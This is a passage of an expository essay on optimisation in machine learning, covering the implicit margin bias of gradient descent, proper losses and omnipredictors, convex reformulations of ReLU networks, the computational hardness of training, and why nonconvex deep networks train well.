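Training a linear predictor with logistic loss can produce a large margin without the user explicitly asking for one. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) showed that this happens when some halfspace classifies every training example correctly. The loss then has no minimum, because scaling up weights that separate the data always lowers it. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening the weight vector, and the vector's direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example.

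The logistic loss has an exponential tail. At a large margin $m$, its slope is about $-e^{-m}$, so an example with a margin of 10 has about 148 times as much influence on the gradient as one with a margin of 15. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to determine the direction of each gradient step.

Two examples are enough to show this. Put one at $(1,0)$ and the other at $(0,2)$, both with the label $+1$, and let the score be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Any two positive weights classify both correctly. Starting from zero with very small steps, descent on the total logistic loss gives weights that satisfy

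$$w_1 + e^{w_1} = 1+t, \qquad 2w_2 + e^{2w_2} = 1+4t,$$

where $t$ is the sum of the step sizes so far.

| $t$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_2/w_1$ | Distance from boundary to nearest example | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 1.48 | 0.561 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 2.99 | 0.65 | 0.837 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 5.30 | 0.58 | 0.867 | 0.00013 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 7.60 | 0.55 | 0.876 | 0.0000013 |
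| Limit | $\infty$ | $\infty$ | 0.50 | 0.894 | 0 |

The first step is in the direction $(1,2)$, the sum of the two examples. The weights then turn slowly towards $(1, 0.5)$, for which both examples are equally far from the boundary. Between $t=100$ and $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the training loss falls by a factor of about ten thousand, while the distance to the boundary increases by less than 5%. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss falls like $1/t$, but that for almost all data sets the error in the direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$. This may be why it often helps to continue training long after the training error has reached zero.

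The proof requires a smooth, decreasing loss with an exponential tail, but it doesn't use convexity. Soudry and colleagues cite later work in which losses with heavier, polynomial tails did not lead to the maximum-margin separator.

The optimiser matters as much as the loss. AdaBoost, if its steps are small, maximises a margin that measures the size of the weights by the sum of their absolute values. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) explains that Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, maximises a margin that measures the weights by the largest absolute value when it uses all the examples at every step. With one example per step, it can converge to a different separator, which in tests on Gaussian data was closer to that of gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) finds that the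 full-data version stays near its own separator even after its individual steps have come to resemble those of gradient descent. Similar results hold for some neural networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that Muon, a newer optimiser, also maximises a margin, with another measure of size. So minimising a surrogate usually produces a large margin of some kind, but the loss alone doesn't determine which kind.

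### Costs that change after training

Suppose a clinic must decide whom to treat for an infection. At first it assigns a loss of 1 to both an unnecessary treatment and a missed infection. Later a more dangerous strain arrives, and the clinic raises the loss for a missed infection to 9.

If a patient is infected with probability $p$, treatment has an expected cost of $1-p$. No treatment has an expected cost of $p$ under the old costs and $9p$ under the new ones. The clinic should therefore treat when $p$ is above 0.5 under the old costs and above 0.1 under the new ones. For a patient with $p=0.2$, treating costs 0.8 on average, while not treating used to cost 0.2 and now costs 1.8, so the clinic should now treat this patient.

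A clinic with a good estimate of $p$ only has to move its threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. A classifier trained to minimise errors would label a patient with a 2% chance of infection and one with a 20% chance "not infected", so the clinic would have to train a new one. The hinge loss has the same drawback, since its best score is $-1$ for both patients.

Minimising log loss or squared loss recovers the probability itself. If the true probability is $\eta$ and the model predicts $p$, the expected log loss is $-\eta\log p-(1-\eta)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative is

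$$\frac{p-\eta}{p(1-p)},$$

which is negative below $\eta$ and positive above it, so the minimum is at $p=\eta$. For squared loss, the derivative is $2(p-\eta)$ and the minimum is the same, so both losses are proper.

Every proper loss is a mixture of losses for single thresholds, and the weights in the mixture show which decisions it emphasises. Reid and Williamson define the loss for threshold $c$ as $c$ for a false alarm and $1-c$ for a miss, so at $c=0.1$ a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm. Squared loss weights every threshold equally, so up to a factor of two it is the average loss for a user whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Log loss weights a threshold by $1/(c(1-c))$, which is 2.8 times as large at 0.1 as at 0.5, and 25 times as large at 0.01. For someone who doesn't yet know how to weigh the two errors, either loss is therefore closer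 to the true loss than the 0-1 loss, which covers only the threshold one half.

### One predictor for many losses

Moving the threshold is certain to work only if the probabilities are right, and a restricted model may not be able to represent them. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features between 0.1 and 1, in which the label is positive with probability $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. With equal costs, the best rule is to predict a positive label when $x_2 < x_1$. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.25 and the best rule is $x_2 < 3x_1$. The boundaries of these two rules are straight lines with different slopes. Moving the threshold of a linear score shifts its boundary without changing the slope, so no single linear score can be optimal for both sets of costs.

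An omnipredictor is a single predictor that works for every loss in some family. For any of these losses, a user can convert its predictions into actions, without looking at the data again, and do almost as well as the rule in a benchmark class that is best for that loss. The true probabilities always meet this definition, but surprisingly, so does something much easier to learn.

Gopalan and colleagues showed that multicalibration is sufficient. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases it gives a probability of 20%, about 20% are positive. Multicalibration also requires that, within each such group, no function in the benchmark class is correlated with the label. For example, if older patients in the 20% group were infected more often and age was in the benchmark class, the predictor would have to give them a higher probability.

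To see why this works, consider any competing rule $c$ that assigns actions to the cases with a prediction of $p$. Suppose we replace each positive case's action with the average of $c$ over the positive cases, and do the same for the negative cases. If the loss is convex in the action, this can't increase the average loss. Because $c$ is uncorrelated with the label, the two averages are equal, so $c$ does no better than a single constant action. The best constant action for a group with a share $p$ of positives is the one the user derives from the prediction.

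Here, convexity restricts the losses that users may have. Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration for the benchmark class isn't always enough for nonconvex losses. According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), a later theorem covers these losses but requires both ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy means that the predictions are right on average under a set of reweightings of the data.

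Serving every user takes little more data than serving one. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that competing with a benchmark class on all bounded proper losses at once takes about as many examples as competing on the 0-1 loss alone, up to logarithmic factors. Learning the true probabilities, by contrast, can take an impractical amount of data. With ten features, and assuming only that the probabilities vary smoothly, halving the error can take about 4,000 times as many examples.

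According to *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026), reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples for multicalibration and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for omniprediction. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is a million examples compared with ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a predictor's multicalibration error can also be NP-hard, even when finding the best rule in the class is easy.

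Many earlier methods that needed the fewest examples produced randomised predictors, so two identical patients could get different probabilities. Gibbs and Tibshirani removed the randomness for proper losses, and Noarov and Roth did so for much broader families of losses.

However, an omnipredictor's predictions need not be believable as probabilities. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that the predictions can be wrong even on average. Suppose half of all patients are infected, in a pattern that no rule in the benchmark class can detect. Predicting 50% for everyone is then as good as any benchmark rule. Raising the prediction to 100% for only the infected patients makes it more accurate for them and no worse for the rest, so the predictor still does at least as well as every benchmark rule. But its average prediction is now 75%, although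 only 50% of patients are infected.

Such a predictor supports good decisions relative to the benchmark, but a clinic that used it to estimate how many doses to order would buy 50% more than it needed. Casacuberta and colleagues also study a stronger guarantee that lets a user work out, from the predictions alone, how much better they do than a benchmark rule. Under mild conditions, they show, this guarantee does require a form of calibration and multiaccuracy.

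### Probabilities that no decision depends on

Estimating probabilities well everywhere can make a simple model worse at the one decision its user faces. Suppose the clinic's patients fall into three equally large age groups with infection risks of 4%, 14% and 95%, from youngest to oldest. The model can split the patients by age only once and must assign one probability to each side. The treatment threshold is 10%, so the clinic should treat the two older groups.

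Minimizing either squared loss or log loss puts the division before the oldest group, because the middle group's 14% is much closer to the youngest group's 4% than to the oldest group's 95%. The two younger groups then share a prediction of 9%, and the clinic treats neither. Dividing after the youngest group gives predictions of 4% and 54.5%, which are much less accurate but lead to the right decision for all three groups. The average loss from these decisions is 0.42 per patient, compared with 0.56 when the division comes before the oldest group.

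A user who knows the threshold can choose a proper loss with most of its weight near 0.1. *The Geometry and Calculus of Losses* (Williamson and Cranko, 2023) develops ways to interpolate between proper losses for any number of classes, which could help with this tailoring. But the division that is best at 0.1 is bad at 0.5, where the clinic would treat the middle group unnecessarily. The model can make only one division, so its designer has to decide which users it should serve. An omnipredictor avoids this choice because it need not belong to the benchmark class, and here it could report all three risks.

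### When test loss rises while errors fall

A surrogate can also be a misleading measure of progress during training. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and tested it on held-out images.

| Passes through the data | Training error | Loss on held-out images | Error on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
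| 200 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The held-out loss more than doubled while the error rate fell by over a quarter. Stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would have produced a worse classifier.

The linear theory explains how this can happen. As the weight vector gets longer, every score grows in magnitude, including those of misclassified examples, whose loss grows in proportion to $\log t$. For instance, if we add two test points with the label $+1$ to the two-point example, at $(1,-1)$ and $(1,-3)$, the predictor misclassifies both at $t=1$, with an average log loss of 1.26. By $t=1{,}000{,}000$ it classifies the first correctly, but the average loss has risen to 4.49, almost all of it from the second.

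Soudry and colleagues conclude that one should monitor the error rate instead, and that the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse. That is true for a user who considers both kinds of error equally bad, but for other users the rise in log loss can signal a real problem. In the example, the probabilities for the two test points at $t=1$ are 45% and 18%, so a clinic that treats patients above a 10% threshold would correctly treat both. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$ the second probability is about 0.01%, and the clinic would miss a case that it previously caught.

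Overconfidence of this kind was a well-known problem with the networks of the 2010s. In a 2017 paper that Gibbs and Tibshirani cite, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that networks of the time were often badly calibrated. They could remove much of the miscalibration by dividing all the logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, which doesn't change any predicted label. In 2021 Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that the most recent image classifiers, particularly those without convolutional layers, were among the best calibrated.

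Stopping gradient descent early can improve both the predicted probabilities and the error rate. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies data whose labels follow a logistic model, so that some are noisy, with enough features to fit every label. If descent stops at the right time, its excess log loss tends to zero as the data grow, whereas running it to convergence makes the excess infinite. Early-stopped descent also needs only polynomially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while any method that fits all the training labels, including the maximum-margin separator, can need exponentially many.

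## Why does convexity end with a single layer of weights?

Langford's second complaint about convex losses was that they limit the choice of model. If the score is linear in the weights, a convex loss of the score is also convex in the weights, however the score depends on the input. For example, $w_1x + w_2x^3$ is nonlinear in $x$ but linear in $w_1$ and $w_2$, so fitting it with a convex loss is a convex problem. In a network with two layers, the second layer's weights multiply the outputs of the first, so the score contains products of weights and the loss is generally not convex.

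### Two weights multiplied together

LeCun, in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, uses the smallest possible example: a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output that must map 0.5 to 0.5 and $-0.5$ to $-0.5$. If we leave out the hidden unit's nonlinearity, the network computes $w_1w_2x$, and its average squared error is

$$F(w_1,w_2) = 0.25\,(w_1w_2-1)^2.$$

The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have a loss of zero, but the point halfway between them, $(0,0)$, has a loss of 0.25. A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so the loss is not convex. The gradient at $(0,0)$ is zero, but the loss falls to 0.14 at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and rises to 0.39 at $(0.5,-0.5)$, so $(0,0)$ is a saddle.

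A small gradient therefore no longer guarantees a low loss. At $(0.001, 0.001)$ the gradient has length 0.0007 and the nearest minimum is about 1.41 away. A convex loss with that gradient and distance would be within 0.001 of its minimum, but this loss is 0.25 above its minimum.

The difficulty in this example comes from how the weights describe the predictor. In terms of the slope $c = w_1w_2$, the loss is $0.25(c-1)^2$, which is convex. One can merge the layers of any purely linear network in this way, but a narrow layer restricts the merged matrix. With two inputs, two outputs and one hidden unit, its rank is at most one. The matrices $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ both have rank one, but their average has rank two, so the set of allowed matrices is nonconvex. Even so, a standard matrix decomposition solves this nonconvex problem for squared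 loss, as Prakhya and Yurtsever (2026) point out in *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*.

Networks with nonlinear hidden units have a further source of nonconvexity. The most common hidden unit is the ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,t)$ when its weighted input is $t$. Two of them can fit LeCun's examples:

$$f(x) = \alpha_1\max(0,u_1x) + \alpha_2\max(0,u_2x).$$

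With $u = (1,-1)$ and $\alpha = (1,-1)$, this equals $x$ everywhere. Swapping the two hidden units gives the same function with different weights, $u = (-1,1)$ and $\alpha = (-1,1)$. Halfway between these settings, all the weights are zero and the loss is again 0.25.

The same argument works for any number of hidden units. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the function the network computes. If the loss were convex in the weights, averaging a best network's weights over all these orders would give another best network. But the hidden units in that average are identical, so together they can compute only what one unit could. Convexity would imply that one hidden unit is as good as ten, but in the example one ReLU can fit only one of the two points. LeCun attributes many of the local minima in network training to such symmetries, and adds that many minima are equivalent,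 so it doesn't matter which of those training reaches.

### Fixed features and one learned layer

A learner can keep its training problem convex by fixing the first layer and training only the last. According to LeCun, the perceptron of 1957 did this, with a first layer that was fixed or random. Later random-feature methods work the same way, and so does boosting, which takes its rules from a fixed collection and learns only their weights.

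Kernel machines are the best-known case. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) describes them as one large layer of template matchers followed by one layer of trainable coefficients. Each matcher measures how similar a new input is to one training example, which serves as its template. A training set of 10,000 examples therefore gives 10,000 features, and training determines only the coefficient of each.

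Adding fixed features can make a hard training problem easy. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest consider a network whose two hidden units each output the sign of a linear score, and whose output depends on whether the two signs differ. Finding weights that fit a set of examples is NP-complete if the inputs can take three values. But the signs differ when the product of the two scores is negative, and that product is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. A halfspace that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can therefore classify any examples that the network can, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

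Keeping the first layer fixed requires a larger model, which usually needs more data. For 100 inputs, the halfspace needs about 5,000 features, and polynomials of degree four would need 4.6 million. Bengio and LeCun accept that a fixed layer followed by a learned one can approximate any function, but argue that it may need far too many features. One of LeCun's examples is computing whether the number of ones in a string of $N$ bits is odd. A tree of $N-1$ simple gates can do this. The standard two-layer circuit needs one gate for every string with an odd number of ones, so for 20 bits it needs 524,288 gates instead of 19.

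### Langford's argument for nonlinear models

Around the start of 2009, Langford argued in *Nearly all natural problems require nonlinearity* against the view that linear predictors are enough. In nearly all the successful applications he knew of in vision, language, robotics and speech, people had either designed features by hand that captured much of the nonlinearity, or trained a nonlinear model. One exception was predicting the next word of a text from the few words before it. The methods of the time did this with what was in effect a linear predictor, but one with an enormous number of features and examples. (Deep networks have since replaced these methods too.)

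Yet many of the new algorithms at machine learning conferences were linear, if one includes kernel methods. Langford considered four possible reasons:

- Linear learning may be sufficient. He thought this was true only when capable people designed the features, which doesn't transfer well to new problems.
- Linear predictors may be useful parts of larger, nonlinear systems. He found this plausible.
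- Nothing else may be fast enough in practice. He saw a grain of truth in this, but noted that a program training a plain linear predictor on a large data set is limited by how fast it can read the data. Most of the processor's time is wasted, so a more complicated model could use it.
- Nothing else may have theoretical guarantees. He agreed that many guarantees exist only for linear predictors, typically with convex losses, but no such theorem can promise that a linear predictor will learn to recognise faces from 10,000 labelled examples.

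One reader asked whether kernels already make linear classifiers nonlinear. The reply was that unless the kernel is learned, the nonlinearity is fixed and only a single layer of weights can be learned. Another reader complained that even research on nonlinear learning often focused on shallow models with convex losses, and recommended Bengio and LeCun's paper.

A third reader brought up bioinformatics, which often has few examples and very many features. People then have to regularise so heavily that a classifier which only compares an example with the average of each class often does as well as a linear support vector machine. The reply was to look for outside knowledge to add, with the concession that a severely restricted linear model may be reasonable if there is none. The shortage of data is a good reason to use a linear model, but it has nothing to do with convexity.

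### Networks with infinitely many hidden units

In *Convex Neural Networks* (2005), Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues showed how to learn features while keeping the problem convex. Their network contains every possible hidden unit from the start, and training adjusts only the outgoing weights instead of learning the incoming weights of a few units. Because the features are fixed, the problem is convex, but it has infinitely many variables. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the outgoing weights makes almost all of them zero. For a finite training set, there is always a solution that uses at most one more hidden unit than there are examples.

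The program can't list infinitely many hidden units, so it adds them one at a time. Each step requires finding the linear classifier that minimises a weighted sum of errors, which is a version of the NP-hard problem of finding the halfspace with the fewest errors. The hard part is now finding the next unit rather than adjusting all the weights together.

In 2017, Bach showed that penalizing the absolute values of the outgoing weights lets such networks learn from fewer examples when the label depends on only a few directions in the input. Penalizing the squares instead turns the infinite network into a kernel machine, which is easy to train but doesn't adapt in this way. With the absolute-value penalty, adding even a single hidden unit requires solving a nonconvex problem for which nobody knew an efficient algorithm, according to Pilanci and Ergen (2020) in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*.

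### An exact convex program for two-layer networks

Pilanci and Ergen removed the product of weights by using a property of ReLUs. A hidden unit with incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weight $\alpha$ adds $\alpha\max(0,u\cdot x)$ to the score. It is active on the training examples where $u\cdot x$ is positive and outputs zero on the rest. Suppose we know this activation pattern and $\alpha$ is positive. On the active examples the unit adds $\alpha u\cdot x = v\cdot x$, where $v=\alpha u$. The training loss depends on $u$ and $\alpha$ only through $v$, so we can train $v$ in their place.

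Two units with the same pattern and positive outgoing weights can be merged by adding their vectors $v$. The same is true of units with negative outgoing weights. Two vectors per pattern are therefore enough, $v_i$ for positive $\alpha$ and $w_i$ for negative $\alpha$. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the training examples, $y$ the list of targets, and $D_i$ a matrix that sets the rows of the inactive examples to zero, the training problem becomes

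$$\min_{v,w}\;\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_i D_iX(v_i-w_i) - y\Big\|^2 + \beta\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|+\|w_i\|\big).$$

Linear constraints keep each vector consistent with its pattern. Other convex losses of the score can replace the squared error.

The penalty corresponds to weight decay, which is usually $\frac\beta2(\|u\|^2+\alpha^2)$ per hidden unit. Dividing $u$ by a positive number and multiplying $\alpha$ by the same number doesn't change the output, and the number that minimizes the weight decay makes it exactly $\beta\|v\|$. This penalty sets most of the vectors to zero, as do the penalties used for sparse models in signal processing, to which Zeger and Pilanci (2026) connect this work. Each remaining vector becomes one hidden unit.

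LeCun's two examples have two patterns, since a hidden unit can be active at 0.5 or at $-0.5$ but not at both. Let $a$ be the slope of the network for positive $x$ and $b$ its slope for negative $x$. Without the penalty, the average squared error is

$$0.125\,\big((a-1)^2+(b-1)^2\big),$$

which is convex and has a single minimum at $a=b=1$. The two solutions that differed only in the order of their hidden units are now the same solution, because a pattern identifies each unit.

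The convex program has the same minimum as ordinary training, provided the network has enough hidden units. The number needed depends on the data but is at most $n+1$ for $n$ examples. The program's size is a more serious limitation. If the examples have rank $r$, which is the number of features when none is redundant, the number of patterns is at most what Cover's formula gives for $n$ points with $r-1$ features (one fewer than $r$ because these hidden units have no constant term). For 1,000 examples in general position, that is 2,000 patterns at rank 2, about a million at rank 3, 83 billion at rank 5 and $5.3\times10^{21}$ at rank 10.

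Pilanci and Ergen's bound on the running time grows like $n^{3r}$, which is polynomial for any fixed rank $r$. For the $3\times3$ filters common in image networks, the rank is nine, so the bound grows like $n^{27}$. But the exponent doesn't depend on the number of hidden units. The best earlier method tried every combination of patterns, so its exponent was the number of input features times the number of hidden units.

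One can also solve the program for only a random sample of patterns. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) cites later proofs that sampling loses little or nothing under suitable conditions. Pilanci and Ergen tested the full and sampled programs on very small problems. On five points on a line, gradient descent often got stuck with eight hidden units and reached the optimum more often with 50. On 50 points in the plane, most runs of gradient descent ended slightly above the optimum, and even the sampled program could do better.

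The result is consistent with the rule about a single layer, because the convex program is still a linear model on fixed features. These features are copies of the inputs, switched on or off according to every possible pattern. The model learns which of these features to use, and solving the program takes a lot of computation because there are so many of them.

### Greater depth and scale

Adding layers multiplies the number of patterns. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) gives a convex program for a three-layer convolutional network, with separate weights for each combination of a pattern in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

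Aslan, Zhang and Schuurmans, in *Convex Deep Learning via Normalized Kernels*, had earlier made training convex at any depth by changing the model. They represent each hidden layer by a matrix of similarities between the training examples. The eigenvalues of this matrix should be 0 or 1, but the method allows any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem convex. Solving this problem is no longer the same as training the original network, and the method did not scale as well as ordinary deep learning.

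*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the number of patterns by assuming that most weights are zero, which makes exact convex training possible on large data sets. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with ten features, and each hidden unit uses only two of the features. There are 45 pairs of features with at most 2,000 patterns each, so 90,000 patterns are enough, compared with $5.3\times10^{21}$ without the restriction.

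Feng and Pilanci apply the convex program to language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights. They leave the language model unchanged and use its internal features as inputs to a small two-layer network, which they train on a sample of patterns. They then fix this network's first layer and fit the second by logistic regression to data on which of two answers people prefer. Their method achieved competitive results with as little as 17.6% of the computation of a standard method that adjusts the language model's own weights. The guarantee of a global optimum covers only the small network, whose input features come from a language model trained in the ordinary, nonconvex way.

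Two other recent papers give exact convex problems for networks of any depth, using an idea that applies to any minimisation. One can choose a probability distribution over settings of the weights, rather than a single setting, and minimise the expected loss. The expected loss is linear in the probabilities, and its minimum equals the original minimum because an average of losses can't be lower than the lowest loss. In the two-weight example, putting half the probability on $(1,1)$ and half on $(-1,-1)$ gives an expected loss of zero, although the weights halfway between them have a loss of 0.25. The hard part is describing the possible distributions.

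Prakhya and Yurtsever do this for linear networks with squared loss. Their program optimises over a table of average values and average products. For a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, the table has 1,201 rows, however many layers and training examples there are. The objective is linear in the table, and the nonconvexity is contained in the requirement that the table come from a real distribution. Optimising under this requirement is computationally hard in general. If several predictors are equally good, the program can return an average of them that the network can't compute. Prakhya and Yurtsever see their result as mainly structural in value, because the matrix decomposition already solves the problem.

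Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization*, obtain an exact convex problem for training nonlinear networks of any depth and width whose weights come from a short list of values. They say that the convex problem is still hard to solve. To find good solutions, they combine ordinary computation with an optical device built for such searches. The resulting network correctly classified 94.95% of the images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with about 1.1 bits per weight.

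### How hard is it to train a small network?

No reformulation can make small networks easy to train in every case unless P = NP, because the training problem itself is hard. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether any weights fit every training example exactly. A threshold unit outputs the sign of its score, and "several" hidden units means fewer than the number of training examples.

| Network | Inputs | Difficulty of an exact fit |
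|---|---|---|
| One threshold unit (a halfspace) | any number | polynomial time |
| Two threshold units feeding a third | any number | NP-complete |
| One ReLU | any number | polynomial time |
| Two ReLUs | any number | NP-hard |
| Several ReLUs, one output | two | NP-complete |
| Several ReLUs, two outputs | two | ∃ℝ-complete |

J. Stephen Judd had shown in 1987 that training networks is NP-complete, even if the network only has to get two thirds of the examples right. But his networks were irregular and grew with the problem. Blum and Rivest proved that training is NP-complete even for a network with just two hidden threshold units and one output unit. This network is hard to train even when a perfect solution exists, whereas a single unit is hard to train only when some errors are unavoidable.

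Their proof uses a puzzle about dividing people into two teams so that no committee has all its members on one team. Each person has a coordinate. The origin is a positive example. Each person's point, with a 1 in that person's coordinate and 0 elsewhere, is a negative example. Each committee's point, with a 1 for every member and 0 elsewhere, is a positive example. Each hidden unit defines a boundary that cuts some of the negative points off from the origin, and the people with those points form a team. If one boundary cut off the points of every member of a committee, it would also cut off the committee's point, which is positive. So any network that fits all the examples gives a solution to the puzzle. Six additional points rule out other ways of combining the two hidden units. With three people and the committees $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, one boundary can cut off person 2's point, and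 the other can cut off the points of persons 1 and 3.

ReLU networks are hard to train too. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) and the work it discusses show that it is NP-hard to minimise the squared error of a single ReLU, and to fit two ReLUs even when an exact fit exists. These proofs require the ReLUs to have many inputs. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) shows that for a single ReLU with $d$ inputs and $n$ training examples, the brute-force running time of about $n^{d}$ is essentially the best possible, under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

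Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training is NP-hard even with two inputs if the number of hidden units can grow. The proof uses ridges, each made of four ReLUs, that rise from 0 to 1, stay flat and fall back to 0. The training examples allow each ridge only a few possible directions, and the choice of direction encodes part of a logic puzzle. An exact fit has zero loss and is already hard to recognise, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a loss within even a thousand times the minimum. This doesn't contradict Pilanci and Ergen, whose program includes a penalty and may need as many hidden units as there are examples.

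The last row of the table concerns ∃ℝ-complete problems, which are probably harder than those in NP. They are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow first proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete for networks with specially chosen connections, and they conjectured that training ordinary networks is as hard. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues confirmed this in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) for ReLU networks with two inputs, two outputs and every connection present.

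An exact fit can also require irrational weights. For example, a network can fit some training sets with only rational coordinates exactly, but only if its weights involve $\sqrt2$. A program that stores weights as finite decimals cannot find such a solution. If the hidden units use functions such as the sigmoid, the problem may not be decidable, according to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024).

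In practice a very close fit is usually enough, and Bertschinger and colleagues think approximate training may be in NP, though nobody has proved it. All these results are about worst-case data sets and apply only to networks with fewer hidden units than training examples. A ReLU network with at least as many hidden units as examples can fit them exactly if no two identical inputs have different labels. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that finds the weights.

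## Why do deep networks train well without convexity?

Bartlett and colleagues observed in 2006 that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. In 2007, the same year Langford listed the flaws of convex losses, LeCun argued that this shift was a mistake because insisting on convexity restricts learners to unsuitable models or makes the models impractically large. Speech and handwriting recognition had long used nonconvex models because they worked better. LeCun wrote that "when empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong," and he considered the evidence for gradient descent on such models overwhelming, even though it had no good guarantees.

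Many people who valued convexity were already working without it. In 2009, a natural language processing researcher wrote that they made a big deal of convexity when teaching and used logistic regression for almost all classification, although almost none of their recent papers relied on convexity. People usually dealt with nonconvexity by choosing a good starting point for the optimisation. For example, they trained a series of increasingly complicated translation models, of which only the first was convex, and used each model's solution to initialise the next. A reader replied that convexity still mattered, and that the interesting choice was between solving a nonconvex problem imperfectly and solving a convex approximation exactly.

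### Learning features and fitting the last layer

LeCun's main evidence was an experiment on photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds. A classifier had to recognise five kinds of object, such as trucks and four-legged animals, or report that none was present. It trained on 291,600 image pairs, and the test used toys not in the training set.

| Classifier | Training problem | Test error |
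|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, on pixels | convex | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network | nonconvex | 7.8% |
| Support vector machine on the network's features | nonconvex, then convex | 5.9% |

For the last row, the experimenters removed the trained network's final layer and used the 100 numbers that had fed into it as input to a support vector machine. This convex method, which had failed on pixels because they were poor features, now did better than the whole network. Bengio and LeCun explain that a Gaussian kernel compares whole images pixel by pixel, and most of the pixels in these images show background.

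The reported error for the network is slightly lower, at 7.2% after 14 passes through the data. A single pass brought the error down to 16.4% and took about a twenty-sixth of the computation that the support vector machine on pixels needed.

However, convolutional networks had an advantage unrelated to convexity. They apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, which builds in the assumption that an object can appear in different places. On handwritten digits, an ordinary two-layer network without this assumption had an error rate of 1.6%, slightly worse than the 1.4% of a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, while convolutional networks reached 0.7% to 0.8%. Nonconvex training was useful because it let people use a suitable architecture and learn its filters.

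### Bad local minima and width

None of this explains why gradient descent finds good filters. Some large networks have bad local minima, so the common guess that they have none is false in general.

In LeCun's two-point example, two ReLUs give a perfect fit if one is active at 0.5 and the other at $-0.5$. If both are active only at 0.5, the network can fit that point but outputs zero at the other, so the average squared error is 0.125. Small changes to the weights leave both units inactive at $-0.5$, so gradient descent gets stuck at a bad local minimum.

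Such minima exist for any number of hidden units, since all the units could be active on the same side. But if the weights start small and random and the steps are small, each unit is equally likely to end up on either side. Training fails only if all the units end up on the same side, which happens half the time with two units, 0.2% of the time with ten, and about twice in a million runs with 20.

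Kenji Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that linear networks of any depth have no bad local minima under squared loss. Chulhee Yun and colleagues later proved that two-layer ReLU networks do have them for almost all practical data sets. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir showed in 2018 that bad minima can exist even when another network of the same size generated the labels, at least for sizes from 6 to 20 hidden units. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended in a bad minimum, but adding a few hidden units made this much rarer. LeCun had already reported from experience that gradient descent is unreliable when a network is just large enough for its task and very consistent when the network is much larger.

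### Saddle points and plateaus

A point with zero gradient can't be a local minimum if the loss curves downwards in any direction. If each of 100 directions curved up or down at random, the chance that all of them curved up would be about $10^{-30}$. This suggests most points with zero gradient in large networks are saddles. For certain random polynomials, mathematicians have proved that nearly all local minima have values in a narrow band. Anna Choromanska, LeCun and colleagues argued in 2015 that the losses of large networks resemble these polynomials, but their argument relied on assumptions that real networks don't satisfy. The result also doesn't bound how long training takes to reach a minimum.

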